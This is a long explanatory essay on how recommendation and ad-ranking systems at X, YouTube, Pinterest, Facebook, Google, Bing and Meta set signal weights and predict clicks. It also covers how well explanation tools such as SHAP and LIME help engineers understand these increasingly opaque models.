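Suppose the better item leads by 4 percentage points on likes, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 2 points, and by 0.1 points on copied links, with an error of 0.1. The weights on likes and copied links should then be in the ratio of 4/2² to 0.1/0.1², or 1 to 10. A rare action can need a much larger weight, which supports X's reasoning. But if the error on copied links doubles to 0.2 points, the ideal ratio becomes 1 to 2.5. The right weight depends on how accurate the model is, so nobody can set it well without considering the model's errors.

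Milli and colleagues tried the formula on data about roughly 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They ranked links from 2017 by six reactions, using Facebook's own weights, weights based only on value, and weights that also allowed for error. The last set gave users the most value, and its top links contained less misinformation and came from better sites. However, the researchers chose closeness to the "love" reaction as an illustrative measure of value. They also gave every user the same ranking of past links, so the test shows that allowing for error can help but doesn't measure how much a live feed would gain.

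### When the predictor changes

As Facebook and Pinterest found, engineers may have to reset a weight whenever a model changes. *ACT*, a YouTube paper by Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), contains the clearest measurement of the problem. The engineers altered a model of long-term user satisfaction in a way they knew would lower a secondary metric, which they describe only as a property of the videos. They left the hand-set weight for that metric unchanged, and the metric fell by 13.4% in live tests. Even routine retraining, with no other change, typically moves the metric by 0.8%.

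YouTube has responded by automating the choice of weights. In 2024 its engineers described a Learned Ranking Function, which learns how to combine predictions of immediate behaviour to increase long-term satisfaction. For secondary goals, staff set a minimum for each metric, and Automated Constraint Targeting (ACT) searches for the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that keep every metric above its minimum.

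To test possible weights, YouTube shows randomly chosen pairs of videos in a small share of requests. Suppose staff want long videos to win at least half of such pairs against short ones. In the first three of four pairs, the current model scores the long video below the short one by 0.04, 0.10 and 0.40. In the fourth, it scores the long video higher. A bonus of 0.05 for long videos is enough, because they then win two pairs. Engineers later release a new model, which scores the long video in the fourth pair 0.06 below the short one. With the same bonus, long videos win only one pair in four. The software raises the bonus to 0.07, and they win two again.

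When ACT chose the weight, the altered model lowered YouTube's metric by 2.25% instead of 13.4%. Across 100 earlier A/B tests, the estimates from random pairs correlated at 0.82 with the metric's changes in live use. The software can repeat the search every day, and it gives each experiment its own weights, so engineers compare new models on equal terms.

This gives the owner firmer control of the outcome but makes the weights less informative. A weight may rise because YouTube wants more long videos or because a new model has started to underrate them. The correction could also hide a fault. If a damaged model scores long videos too low, a larger bonus may keep the metric above its minimum, and engineers lose a warning that would have prompted them to investigate. YouTube has since gone further, using AI agents to write the reward functions that set its models' objectives.

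### One setting at Pinterest

Pinterest's system sets two of its weights separately for each request. Zhou and colleagues explain that engineers there used to need weeks or months to test and launch new weights, which then applied to all users. Now a second learned model uses the user's profile, recent actions and device to choose one of 49 pairs of weights. Each pair has one weight for saving a pin and one for viewing related pins. The remaining weights stay fixed.

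To collect training data, Pinterest used random pairs of weights for 1.25% of requests over several weeks. From these the second model learned to estimate the chance of a save and the chance of a related-pin view under each pair. It picks the pair with the highest value of

α × chance of a related-pin view + (1 − α) × chance of a save

Suppose one pair of weights gives a 40% chance of a related-pin view and a 10% chance of a save, and another gives 50% and 8%. With α at 0.1, the weighted totals are 0.130 and 0.122, so the system uses the first pair. With α at 0.3, they are 0.190 and 0.206, so it uses the second. Staff choose only α, and they can change it without retraining anything.

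Before going live, the team forecast the effect of each setting from the random data. It then ran two-week tests against the old fixed weights:

| α | Saves, forecast | Saves, measured | Related-pin views, forecast | Related-pin views, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

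The forecasts ranked the three settings correctly on both metrics, which is what staff need to choose between them. The predicted sizes of the changes were less reliable, especially for related pins. When the team used different settings for different groups of users, some forecasts had the wrong sign. For people who were neither regular savers nor regularly active, one setting was forecast to raise saves by 0.70% but lowered them by 2.44%. Chance probably doesn't explain all of that difference, because regular savers got the same setting in all three versions of the test and their results differed by less than half a percentage point.

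Pinterest also ran a test that comes close to measuring what a hand-set weight can do. Its learned system gave related-pin views an average weight of 11.83, 30% above the usual 9.1. The team fixed that weight at 11.83 for everyone and fixed the weight on saves at the learned system's average too. Related-pin views rose by only 0.07%, and saves fell by 0.24%. The learned system, with the same weights on average, raised related-pin views by 0.21% and saves by 0.12%. The gain came from varying the weights between requests, which no employee could do by hand.

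The owner now has one setting whose direction is easy to understand, but individual results are harder to explain. To explain why one pin ranked above another, an engineer must look up the weights the system used for that request. Understanding why it used those weights requires explaining a second neural network.

### Creators read the weights too

Users and creators react to a ranking, and their reactions can change how useful an action is as a signal. According to Milli and colleagues, YouTube shifted its focus from views towards likes and dislikes to discourage misleading titles, which attract clicks from people who don't value the video. Facebook's staff chose its weights but not how political parties would respond to them. Parties in Europe reportedly told the company that its change of weights had pushed them towards more negative messages.

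Publishing the weights makes such reactions easier. Two days after X's August release, the marketing agency Foreground Digital advised its readers to write posts that people would forward, avoid annoying anyone, and space out their posts. It also pointed out that clips shorter than ten seconds gain nothing from the weight for watching video. Some of this advice could improve the feed, since a post worth forwarding may be worth reading. But the agency's readers could also try to raise a post's ranking by asking their followers to copy the link.

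In the model Milli and colleagues use, such tricks do users no harm. Both producers put in the same effort, which cancels out, so the better item is as likely to win as before. The producers are worse off because each has to work just to keep up with the other. This result depends on the assumption that effort doesn't change an item's quality, but a party that writes angrier posts changes what users read, whichever party ranks first.

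An A/B test is a poor way to predict how creators will adapt to new weights. Creators publish for everyone, so they can't easily adapt to weights that apply to 1% of users, and if they do adapt, the control group sees the same altered posts. Milli and colleagues suggest watching indirect signs instead, such as whether new weights favour low-quality sites, because weights that do would probably also encourage people to produce more low-quality material.

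Suppose many creators on X start asking people to copy their links. Some users comply, Phoenix learns from the new data to predict more link copying, and these posts rank higher. X's engineers could cut the weight on link copying from 20 to 5 without retraining the model, but they would first have to notice that people's reasons for copying links had changed since the engineers chose 20.

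## What engineers could still explain as ad prediction models grew

X's staff decide how much a predicted reply is worth, whereas in an ad auction advertisers decide how much a click is worth by bidding for it. The platform multiplies each bid by a learned model's estimate of the chance of a click. That estimate affects which ads people see and what advertisers pay, so companies have had strong reasons to improve it. Ling, Deng and colleagues estimated in *Model Ensemble for Click Prediction in Bing Search Ads* that a 0.1% gain in accuracy would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars.

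Engineers switched to learned models for click prediction early and have kept replacing them with larger ones for more than a decade. Their papers show which kinds of explanation they gave up and what they relied on instead.

### Bids, predictions and prices

Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues (2010), in *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising*, describe the auction that search engines used. Advertisers bid on keywords. When a user's query matches those keywords, the search engine ranks the ads by

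rank score = bid × predicted chance of a click

Each advertiser then pays just enough per click to keep its place:

price = rank score of the next ad / own predicted chance of a click

In *Click Prediction with adPredictor at Microsoft Advertising*, Quiñonero Candela, Graepel and colleagues (2010) give what they call an over-simplified example for the query "flowers". In the last column, they add an error by making the prediction for florist B 20% too high.

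| Florist | Bid | Chance of a click | Rank score | Price per click | Price after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 | 10% | 0.10 | $0.80 | $0.96 |
| B | $2.00 | 4% | 0.08 | $1.25 | $1.04 |
| C | $0.10 | 50% | 0.05 | $0.05 | $0.05 |

The error raises B's predicted chance to 4.8% and its rank score to 0.096. The ads stay in the same order, but A pays 16 cents more per click although its ad has not changed, and B pays 21 cents less.

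If B had bid $2.20, the same error would also have changed the order of the ads. B's score should be 0.088, but the model would calculate 0.106, which is higher than A's 0.10. The top ad would be one that 4% of users click instead of one that 10% click. B would pay $2.08 per click, and the search engine would earn about 8.3 cents from the top place each time it showed the page, instead of the 8.8 cents it would earn with A there.

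If every prediction were 20% too high, the order of the ads and their prices would stay the same, because the errors cancel out. But the platform also uses a minimum score to decide whether to show an ad at all. If the minimum were 0.05, an ad that should score 0.045 would score 0.054 and appear.

An ad model therefore needs to be well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among ads given a 2% chance of a click, about 2% should get one. A web search ranker doesn't need calibration, since only the order of its scores matters. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022), a paper about Google's search ads, adds that calibration on average isn't enough, because the auction compares individual ads.

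Calibration is also a poor measure of how well a model distinguishes good ads from bad ones. If people click 2% of all ads, a model that predicts 2% for every ad has perfect average calibration but is useless for ranking them.

### One weight for each value

Microsoft held an internal competition to find a better click predictor for Bing. The winner, adPredictor, replaced the existing one in the summer of 2009 and was soon handling between 10 billion and 100 billion ad showings a year. It has a separate weight for every value of every feature, such as each ad's ID and each position on the page, and makes a prediction by adding up the weights that apply.

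The model is Bayesian, which here means that it stores each weight as a bell curve, with a mean μ for the best estimate and a variance σ² for the uncertainty. The prediction is

P(click) = Φ(Σμ / √(β² + Σσ²))

The function Φ turns the result into a probability, and β is a constant for random noise in people's behaviour. If β is 1 and the means for each of two ads add up to −1.3, the prediction is 9.9% for a familiar ad with a total variance of 0.02 and 17.9% for a new ad with a total variance of 1. The new ad's prediction is higher because uncertainty pulls it towards 50%. An engineer can read how much the ad, its position and the query match each contributed, and how uncertain each contribution is.

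*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar model at Google, a logistic regression that adds up coefficients and passes the sum through the sigmoid curve used in the puncture formula. The model had billions of possible features, but only a few hundred applied to any one ad. A coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of a click, so it would raise a 2% prediction to 3.9%. To explain a prediction, an engineer could list the few hundred coefficients, starting with the largest.

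Although the model's formula fits on one line, nobody could understand the whole model by reading its coefficients. An engineer who read one per second would need almost 32 years to get through a billion. Most coefficients would also mean little in isolation. Features for an ad, its campaign and its advertiser overlap heavily, so the ad's coefficient depends on how much of its success the training algorithm has already credited to the advertiser. In some of Google's models, half of the distinct features appeared only once in billions of training examples.

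Google's engineers valued being able to understand the model's individual features. They tried hashing, which saves memory by making several features share one coefficient, but it reduced accuracy before it saved enough memory to be worthwhile. They preferred to keep "interpretable (non-hashed)" features.

McMahan and colleagues report several other ideas that had worked elsewhere but failed at Google. One was dropout, which randomly hides some inputs during training. The engineers found a plausible explanation only after the experiment: dropout helps with images, where nearly every input carries information, but an ad has few active features, so hiding some of them just throws data away. Another idea, averaging models trained on different sets of features, made the predictions between 0.1% and 0.6% worse.

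Google corrected the model's predictions with a separate calibration layer. In its simplest form, the layer replaces a prediction p with γp^κ and learns the two constants from recent clicks. If ads with a 2.5% prediction get clicks only 2% of the time, the layer can lower the prediction to 2% without anyone knowing why the model was wrong. Keeping the layer separate also let one team work on the auction while another worked on the model. But McMahan and colleagues warned that they couldn't guarantee the layer's effect in theory, because the corrected predictions change which ads people see, which affects the next day's data.

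The team also kept an index of which models used each signal. The index covered thousands of signals and hundreds of models and let engineers warn the right people when somebody replaced a signal. D. Sculley, who worked on this system, later warned about the hidden dependencies that such an index can reveal.

### From tree paths to embedding tables

Facebook had over 750 million daily users and a million advertisers when it described its predictor in *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014). Quiñonero Candela and Ralf Herbrich, who had worked on adPredictor, also worked on this system. It combined boosted trees with logistic regression and did over 3% better than either method alone.

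Each tree sorts each showing of an ad into a leaf, and the regression gives each leaf a coefficient. One leaf might hold cases where the user clicked a sports ad this week and the new ad is for bicycles. Engineers at Microsoft and Google had to create such combinations themselves for the model to use them, but here the trees find them. An engineer can still follow the path to a leaf and see what its coefficient applies to. With many trees, however, a prediction has too many small contributions to make a useful explanation, as with Yahoo's ranker.

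*Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (2016) describes a model that combines a linear "wide" part, whose coefficients engineers could read, with a "deep" neural network, which they couldn't interpret in the same way. The model ranked apps in the Google Play store rather than ads, but the problem is much the same. The wide part has features for combinations, such as a user who has a cycling app and is looking at a route planner. It can learn how often a combination led to an installation, but only for combinations in the data. The deep part can make reasonable estimates for the others. In live tests the design raised the number of apps people installed by 3.9%, according to *Evaluating Deep Vs. Wide & Deep Learners As Contextual Bandits* (2022). The coefficients in the wide part explained only part of each score.

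The deep part uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that Google's RankBrain also uses for words. In recommendation and ad models, they usually come from embedding tables, which have one row for each user, ad or other item. The model learns all the numbers in the tables during training and looks up the rows it needs. *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's version, DLRM. One small network processes ordinary numbers, such as a user's age. The model combines the result with the rows from the tables, and a second network turns the combination into a click probability.

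Embedding tables make up most of such a model. *Embedding Compression in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that the tables in Baidu's ad system take up 10 terabytes, enough for 2.5 trillion numbers at four bytes each. Naumov and colleagues wrote that networks of this type were "not well studied or understood", although *Learning to Collide* (2022) describes their model, DLRM, as representative of the recommenders that Facebook was running.

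A small example shows why an engineer can't read an embedding like a coefficient. Suppose a user's row is (0.9, −0.2), a bicycle ad's is (0.8, 0.1) and a perfume ad's is (−0.3, 0.7). To compare the user with an ad, the model multiplies their first numbers, multiplies their second numbers, and adds the two products. The bicycle ad scores 0.70 and the perfume ad −0.41.

Rotating all three points by a quarter turn changes the rows to (0.2, 0.9), (−0.1, 0.8) and (−0.7, −0.3). Every number is different, but the comparisons still give 0.70 and −0.41. The user's 0.9 therefore has no meaning on its own, because only the positions of the rows relative to each other matter. Engineers can list an ad's nearest neighbours and check whether they look sensible, which is useful but much vaguer than reading a coefficient.

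Tables also bring back the shared numbers Google had avoided in 2013. Meta (2026) explains that a table with too many rows leads the model to memorise its training data, while one with too few forces unrelated items to share a row. If a new bakery shared a row with a casino, clicks on the casino's ads would change the predictions for the bakery's ads. An engineer could find this by looking up which advertisers share the row, but would first have to suspect the problem. Meta now gives features more or fewer rows depending on how sparse their data are, removes rows the model doesn't use, and lets several features share one table.

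### Models of a user's history

Older models summarised a user's past in features that engineers designed, such as the number of clicks in the last week. Sequence models instead take the user's individual actions as input, in order. A prominent example is HSTU, which Zhai, Liao and colleagues at Meta published in 2024 as a design for recommenders with around a trillion parameters.

Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the company's current system for ads. A large transformer processes thousands of a user's past actions ahead of time and stores the result as an embedding. When the user opens the app, a smaller model combines that embedding with recent actions and the available ads. It uses attention, which gives each past action a weight that depends on the ad. For a bicycle ad, a visit to a bike shop's page might get 80% of the weight, a holiday video 15% and a shoe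 purchase 5%.

An engineer could read those three percentages in the first layer. The next layer works on mixtures of actions, so its weights no longer correspond to individual actions. The stored embedding doesn't list the purchases that shaped it. Engineers can remove an action from the history and run the model again to see whether the prediction changes, but they can't read the reason directly from any of the model's numbers.

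Meta (2025) describes its largest ad model, GEM, which it uses mainly to train hundreds of smaller models that choose the ads. The smaller models learn partly from real clicks and partly from GEM's predictions, a method called distillation. Sometimes Meta first uses GEM to train an intermediate model, then uses that model to train the others. Because GEM's predictions can be out of date or may not suit a particular part of the app, a small component adjusts them using recent results. If a small model makes a strange prediction, the cause could be in any of these stages, and an error in GEM could in principle reach hundreds of models. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that the computation used to train GEM grew fourfold in 12 months.

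Another system, the Adaptive Ranking Model, began running on Instagram in late 2025. It has around a trillion parameters and returns results in roughly a tenth of a second. It sends each request to a model whose complexity suits it, so an engineer who wants to explain why an ad was shown must first find out which model scored it.

Meta's reported gains are large for a mature business. GEM raised conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) by 5% on Instagram and 3% in Facebook's feed in the second quarter of 2025. The Adaptive Ranking Model raised conversions by 3% and click rate by 5% for the Instagram users it served. By August 2026, sequence models and other improvements had together added 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. These figures overlap, so adding them would overstate the total gain. Outside Meta, *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026)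 reports up to 4.2% more ad revenue than a system built around DLRM. Its model generates codes for ads, and engineers train it with rewards for business value.

Meta found that its sequence models improve by about the same amount each time computation doubles. If one doubling cuts the error by 0.1%, an eightfold increase, which is three doublings, should cut it by about 0.3%. Engineers can therefore forecast the average benefit of a bigger model before they train it, but they can't tell from this forecast which ads will appear more often, or to whom.

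### Retraining the same model at Google

Anil and colleagues describe running Google's search ads predictor, which had billions of weights, had trained on over 100 billion examples, and might have dozens of engineers trying to improve it at once. They found that results from published research rarely carried over, so they had to rely mainly on experiments. They considered an accuracy gain of 0.1% significant.

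| Change | Accuracy gain | Extra training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training on pairs of ads, as in RankNet | 0.81% | about 1% |
| Learning from a larger model | 0.4–0.5% | under 1% |
| A better optimisation method | 0.44% | 10% |
| A component that combines features | 0.18% | 3% |
| Doubling the size of the network | 0.13% | 36% |

The most helpful change increased training compute by only about 1%, while doubling the network added the most compute and helped least. The second row leaves out the compute for the larger model, which many smaller ones can share. An engineer could hardly have worked out this ranking from the weights.

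Engineers found that two copies of the same model, trained with the same settings and data, could differ by as much as 20% in their predictions for individual ads, even though their average accuracy was the same. For example, one copy might predict 9% for an ad and the other 11%, a gap equal to 20% of their average. With a bid of $1, the ad would score 0.09 with the first copy and lose to a rival at 0.10, but it would score 0.11 with the second copy and win.

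The argument that engineers understand a model if they know how it was trained depends on their being able to repeat the training and get essentially the same model. At Google, starting two training runs from the same weights either didn't produce matching models or did so but reduced accuracy. Training uses many chips at once, and small differences in timing and rounding can grow. After launch the models diverge further, because each one learns from the ads it selected. A new model could therefore look better in an experiment but lose its advantage when engineers retrained it for release.

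Averaging three copies cut the typical difference from 17% to 12%, but it meant maintaining three networks. The engineers then traced part of the problem to the sharp corner at zero in the function max(0, z), which appears throughout such networks and in the puncture example. Rounding off the corner brought the difference below 10% with a single network and raised accuracy by 0.1%. The engineers had found a general cause of the differences and a way to reduce them, but they had not found out why any particular ad got a different prediction.

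A model could also make correct predictions for the wrong reason. Good ads usually appear near the top of the page, so a model can wrongly learn that position, rather than relevance, causes the clicks. For a good ad at the top, it predicts the same click rate as a model that correctly learned the effect of relevance. But it underrates good ads lower down, so Google would show fewer of them.

Google's remedy was a training penalty that applied whenever the average prediction for a chosen group of examples, for example good ads that had appeared at the bottom of the page, differed from the actual click rate. Errors on three test groups fell by 15%, 75% and 43%, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Retrained copies of the model also differed 85% less in how many ads they showed. The method required engineers to know which groups to choose.

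They also had a problem with unfamiliar inputs that more ordinary data could not solve. Google avoids showing irrelevant ads, so its logs contain few examples of people ignoring them. But the model has to predict low click rates for those ads to keep them off the page.

### What averages leave out

Engineers could conclude from this that they no longer need to interpret their models. The argument is stronger for ads than for most things that companies rank. Clicks arrive constantly, and Google's model predicts the outcome of each example before training on it, so every example also tests the model. A calibration layer can correct many errors even if engineers don't know the cause. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed ad servers among the systems that need no explanation, and accuracy kept improving as the models became harder to interpret.

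One objection is that calibration and experiments measure averages, which can hide what happens to particular groups of users and advertisers. In 2013, McMahan and colleagues at Google warned that a small overall gain may combine improvements in some countries or topics with losses in others. They built a tool called GridViz that showed accuracy separately for each topic, country or page layout, and coloured the results so that people could spot odd ones. There were hundreds of useful ways to divide the data, and combining just three of them, with 50 countries, 100 topics and four layouts, would give 20,000 groups.

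A model can be accurate on average but wrong about particular groups of advertisers. Suppose new advertisers account for 10% of ad showings and established ones for 90%, and the model predicts a 2% click rate for both. The true rates are 2.9% for new advertisers and 1.9% for established ones, so the overall rate is 2% and the model looks perfectly calibrated. But a new advertiser that bids $1 gets a score of 0.020 instead of 0.029, and loses to every rival that scores between the two. If it beats an ad with a score of 0.015, it pays 75 cents per click instead of 52. Its ads also appear less often, which gives the model less data to correct the error.

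Engineers can fix this once they think to check new advertisers separately. But Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) found in *MCGrad* that practitioners often struggle to name such groups in advance. Their method, which Meta uses in hundreds of its models, improves calibration within groups without requiring anyone to list them, and often improves other measures of accuracy too. This supports the first view, because further measurement can reveal errors that earlier measurement missed. It also suggests that many models that looked fine on average had correctable errors.

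Better calibration can't fix a problem caused by accurate predictions. Suppose 3% of men and 2% of women would click an ad for lorry-driving jobs, and the employer bids $1, so the ad scores 0.03 for men and 0.02 for women. If a rival ad scores 0.025 for everyone, every man sees the job ad and no woman does. The predictions are correct for both groups, so they would pass a calibration test. The company has to decide whether to accept that outcome, but it will only notice it if someone checks who sees which ads.

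The published results support the first view on accuracy and revenue, but they don't show that nobody was harmed, because companies mostly report totals. Meta, for example, says that its Adaptive Ranking Model benefits "businesses of all sizes" but gives no separate figures for small and large ones. Google's retrained copies also show that two models with equal averages can treat the same advertiser differently.

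When an advertiser's ads stop appearing, an engineer can still find the immediate cause in the auction. For instance, the bid may be unchanged while the predicted click rate has fallen from 4% to 3%. With Google's 2013 model, the engineer could then have compared the coefficients behind the two predictions to find which ones had changed. Meta's current models would require the engineer to change the inputs one at a time and see how the prediction changes.

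## Do explanation tools restore understanding?

Many explanation tools automate what an engineer does by hand when changing one input to an ad model and running it again. The tools alter a model's inputs, record how the output changes, and present the results as a chart or a short list of numbers. Most of them work on any model, however large, because they need only its inputs and outputs. The small network from the puncture example is a good test of these tools because anyone can calculate its scores and check the tools' results.

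### Shuffling, averaging and fitting a line

The network scores the club guide (A) at 1.30, the magazine article (B) at 0.79 and the content farm (C) at −0.30.

Feature importance measures how much a model relies on a signal overall. One common method shuffles the signal's values among the pages and records how far NDCG falls. If A and C swap text matches, C moves into first place, so text match is important. Links have an importance of zero, because the order stays A, B, C however the engineer shuffles the three link counts. Yet the network's response to links is why it ranks the official notice, which has 2,000 of them, far below the content farm.

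A partial dependence plot shows how the average score changes with one signal. To draw the plot for links, an engineer gives every page the same number of links, averages the scores, and repeats this with other numbers.

| Links given to every page | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.30 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| 70 | 1.75 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 1.67 | 0.49 | −0.30 | 0.62 |

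The plot shows only the last column. Going from 30 links to 200 barely changes the average, but it raises A's score by 0.37 and lowers C's by 0.30.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a single score. It makes many slightly altered copies of a page, scores them, and fits a weighted sum to the results. For page C, the weighted sum adds 0.39 for each extra 0.1 of text match and subtracts 0.23 for each extra 100 links. This is accurate for pages similar to C but not for A, whose score would rise with another 100 links.

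### Shapley values for two signals

Lloyd Shapley proposed his values in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. In machine learning, the players are signals and the gain is the difference between a page's score and a baseline, such as another page's score. SHAP, a popular software package, estimates these values. The formula for signal i, as given by Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, is

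φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of signals, and the sum runs over every set S of the other signals. The value v(S) is the score when the signals in S have the page's values and the rest have the baseline's. With two signals, the first bracket is always ½, so each signal's share is the average of its effect when it changes first and its effect when it changes second.

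Suppose an engineer wants to know why C scores 1.60 less than A:

| Text match | Links | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (A's) | 30 (A's) | 1.30 |
| 0.9 (A's) | 200 (C's) | 1.67 |
| 0.4 (C's) | 30 (A's) | 0.00 |
| 0.4 (C's) | 200 (C's) | −0.30 |

Changing the links adds 0.37 if done first and subtracts 0.30 if done second, so their share is the average, +0.03. Text match's share is the average of −1.30 and −1.97, or −1.63. The two shares add up to the whole gap of −1.60.

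If the engineer compares C with B instead, links get −0.30 and text match −0.79. Each answer is correct for its own baseline. But an engineer who sees only one could believe that C's links make almost no difference or that they do real damage, depending on the baseline.

Exact calculation also becomes impossible with many signals. With 200 signals there are 2²⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁶⁰, so the software usually scores a sample of them and estimates the shares by regression.

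### Explaining an order

These tools explain the scores a ranker gives to pages, but users see the order of the pages. *RankingSHAP* (2024) identifies this as the obstacle to using SHAP on rankers. A signal that adds 0.3 to every page's score doesn't change the order. *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the same is true of any term that depends only on the query, such as one for the time of day. Such a term cancels out when the ranker compares two pages.

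RankingSHAP and a similar method, *RankSHAP* (2024), therefore divide the credit for the order of a whole list among the signals. Roughly, they hide a signal for all the pages at once and measure how the order changes. If every page in the puncture example gets 70 links, the order stays A, B, C. If every page gets a text match of 0.63, the average of the three, the order becomes B, C, A. Text match decides the order here, even though links account for part of the gap between B's score and C's. The engineer still has to choose what to explain, such as the first result, one pair of pages or the quality of the whole list, and the explanations may differ.

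### Mostly for debugging

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations. The organisations that used explanation tools mostly gave them to their own engineers, to debug models and check them before release. They seldom showed explanations to the people the models affected. Feature importance was the most common technique, usually calculated with Shapley values. None of the interviewees had deployed a tool that explains a model as a whole.

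One company in the study detects drivers' facial expressions from video. Its engineers used heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, and found that a model meant to detect raised cheeks was relying on the mouth. People often raise their cheeks when they smile, so the model had learned the wrong cue. This is a success on the third test, repair. But the engineers couldn't combine heatmaps from 100 million frames into anything useful. A search team would have a similar problem with millions of queries. It could average Shapley values, but in the puncture example an average would mix the +0.37 and the −0.30.

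An insurer tried a tool that looks for the training examples with the most influence on a prediction. Such a tool could be useful to a ranking team, which usually repairs a model by changing its training examples. But the insurer found the calculation too slow, and the tool kept returning the same few unusual drivers, whichever customer's prediction it was meant to explain.

None of the eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues list ranks items or selects ads. There is little public evidence from ranking teams, apart from cases such as Google's debugging window and Bing's habit of retiring features that have little effect. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) reports that research on what news-recommendation engineers need from explanations is still sparse. It cites 22 interviews at the BBC, where policies call for explainability but teams interpret the requirement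 differently.

### Confidence without better decisions

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of whether such tools help professionals. The researchers watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. They had prepared six problems for the data scientists to notice. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, which made the predictions jump at that age. Some of the data scientists used SHAP, and others used a readable model with plots of its parts.

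On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

In a follow-up survey of 197 people, about half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. They trusted the model less than the other participants did, but found the explanations just as reasonable. Around two-thirds of all participants rated the model fairly ready for use. People with more machine learning experience were more cautious.

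Every participant had a tool, so the study can't show whether they would have found fewer problems without one. They also had little time with unfamiliar data, whereas a search engineer may have worked on the same signals for years.

A 2026 study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did include a control condition. Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases such as suspicious payments. They saw a model's score either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in the missing signals. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49% to 58%. The participants were judging cases, not repairing the model, so the study doesn't test debugging directly. Still, an engineer who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate may stop looking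 for a fault too soon.

People's satisfaction with a tool is therefore weak evidence that it works. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) tested three explanation methods with ten novices and ten experts to measure usability and satisfaction. Neither measure would reveal the problem that Kaur and colleagues found.

### When the tools disagree

LIME gives C's links a negative weight, while Shapley values measured against A give them a small positive share. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite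 method, or didn't know what to do.

Some of these conflicts arise because the tools measure different things. LIME estimates what would happen if C had slightly more links. The Shapley value divides up the existing gap between C and A. An engineer who wants to repair the ranking usually needs LIME's estimate, but can easily misread the Shapley value as that estimate.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attribution method can assign a signal the same share in two models that respond in opposite ways when the signal increases. The result holds for sufficiently flexible classes of models, such as neural networks, and for methods with two properties. The shares must add up to the difference between the score and the baseline, and if the model is a plain sum of separate functions, each signal's share must depend only on its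 own function. Shapley values have both properties.

Suppose an engineer uses only the shares to decide whether raising a signal would raise the score. For the models that are hardest to tell apart,

chance of recognising a rise + chance of recognising a fall ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also gives ½ + ½ = 1. The puncture network is a mild case, in which C's links have a share of +0.03 but adding 100 more lowers C's score by 0.23.

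A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether engineers could use an explanation to tell which way to change a feature, or to tell whether small changes to it mattered at all. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the three image datasets. Ranking signals are more like tabular data, so a search team should probably prefer a local method, such as LIME or gradients, for these two tasks.

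Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of stating the question precisely and running the model many times. If each random change to a signal has a 4% chance of revealing an effect, 100 runs have a 98% chance of finding it (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). In a more demanding example with ten features, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models that respond. A company that owns the ranker can often do that many runs.

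### Rankers that people can read

A different approach is to build a model that needs no separate explanation. A generalised additive model calculates a score as a sum of curves, one for each signal:

score = f₁(signal 1) + f₂(signal 2) + …

An algorithm chooses the shape of each curve, and an engineer can then plot it and see exactly how much any value of the signal adds. Zhuang and colleagues, all at Google, built such rankers with a small neural network for each curve. They also let facts about the request, such as the user's region, change the weight of each curve. On data from the Chrome Web Store, this raised NDCG for the first five results from 34.9% to 39.9%.

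They measured the cost of readability on a public Microsoft dataset with 136 signals per page:

| Ranker | NDCG, first five results |
|---|---|
| Additive model trained to predict ratings | 33.6% |
| Additive model trained on the order | 43.3% |
| Ordinary neural network | 45.4% |
| Ordinary network fed with the curves' outputs | 46.3% |

The best additive model scores 4.6% lower than the ordinary network. The last row is encouraging because the readable curves helped the opaque network, but the resulting ranker is also opaque.

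An additive model performs worse partly because it can't represent interactions between features. In the puncture network, extra links raise the score of a page that matches the query well and lower the score of one that matches badly. An additive model has to add the same amount for 200 links in both cases.

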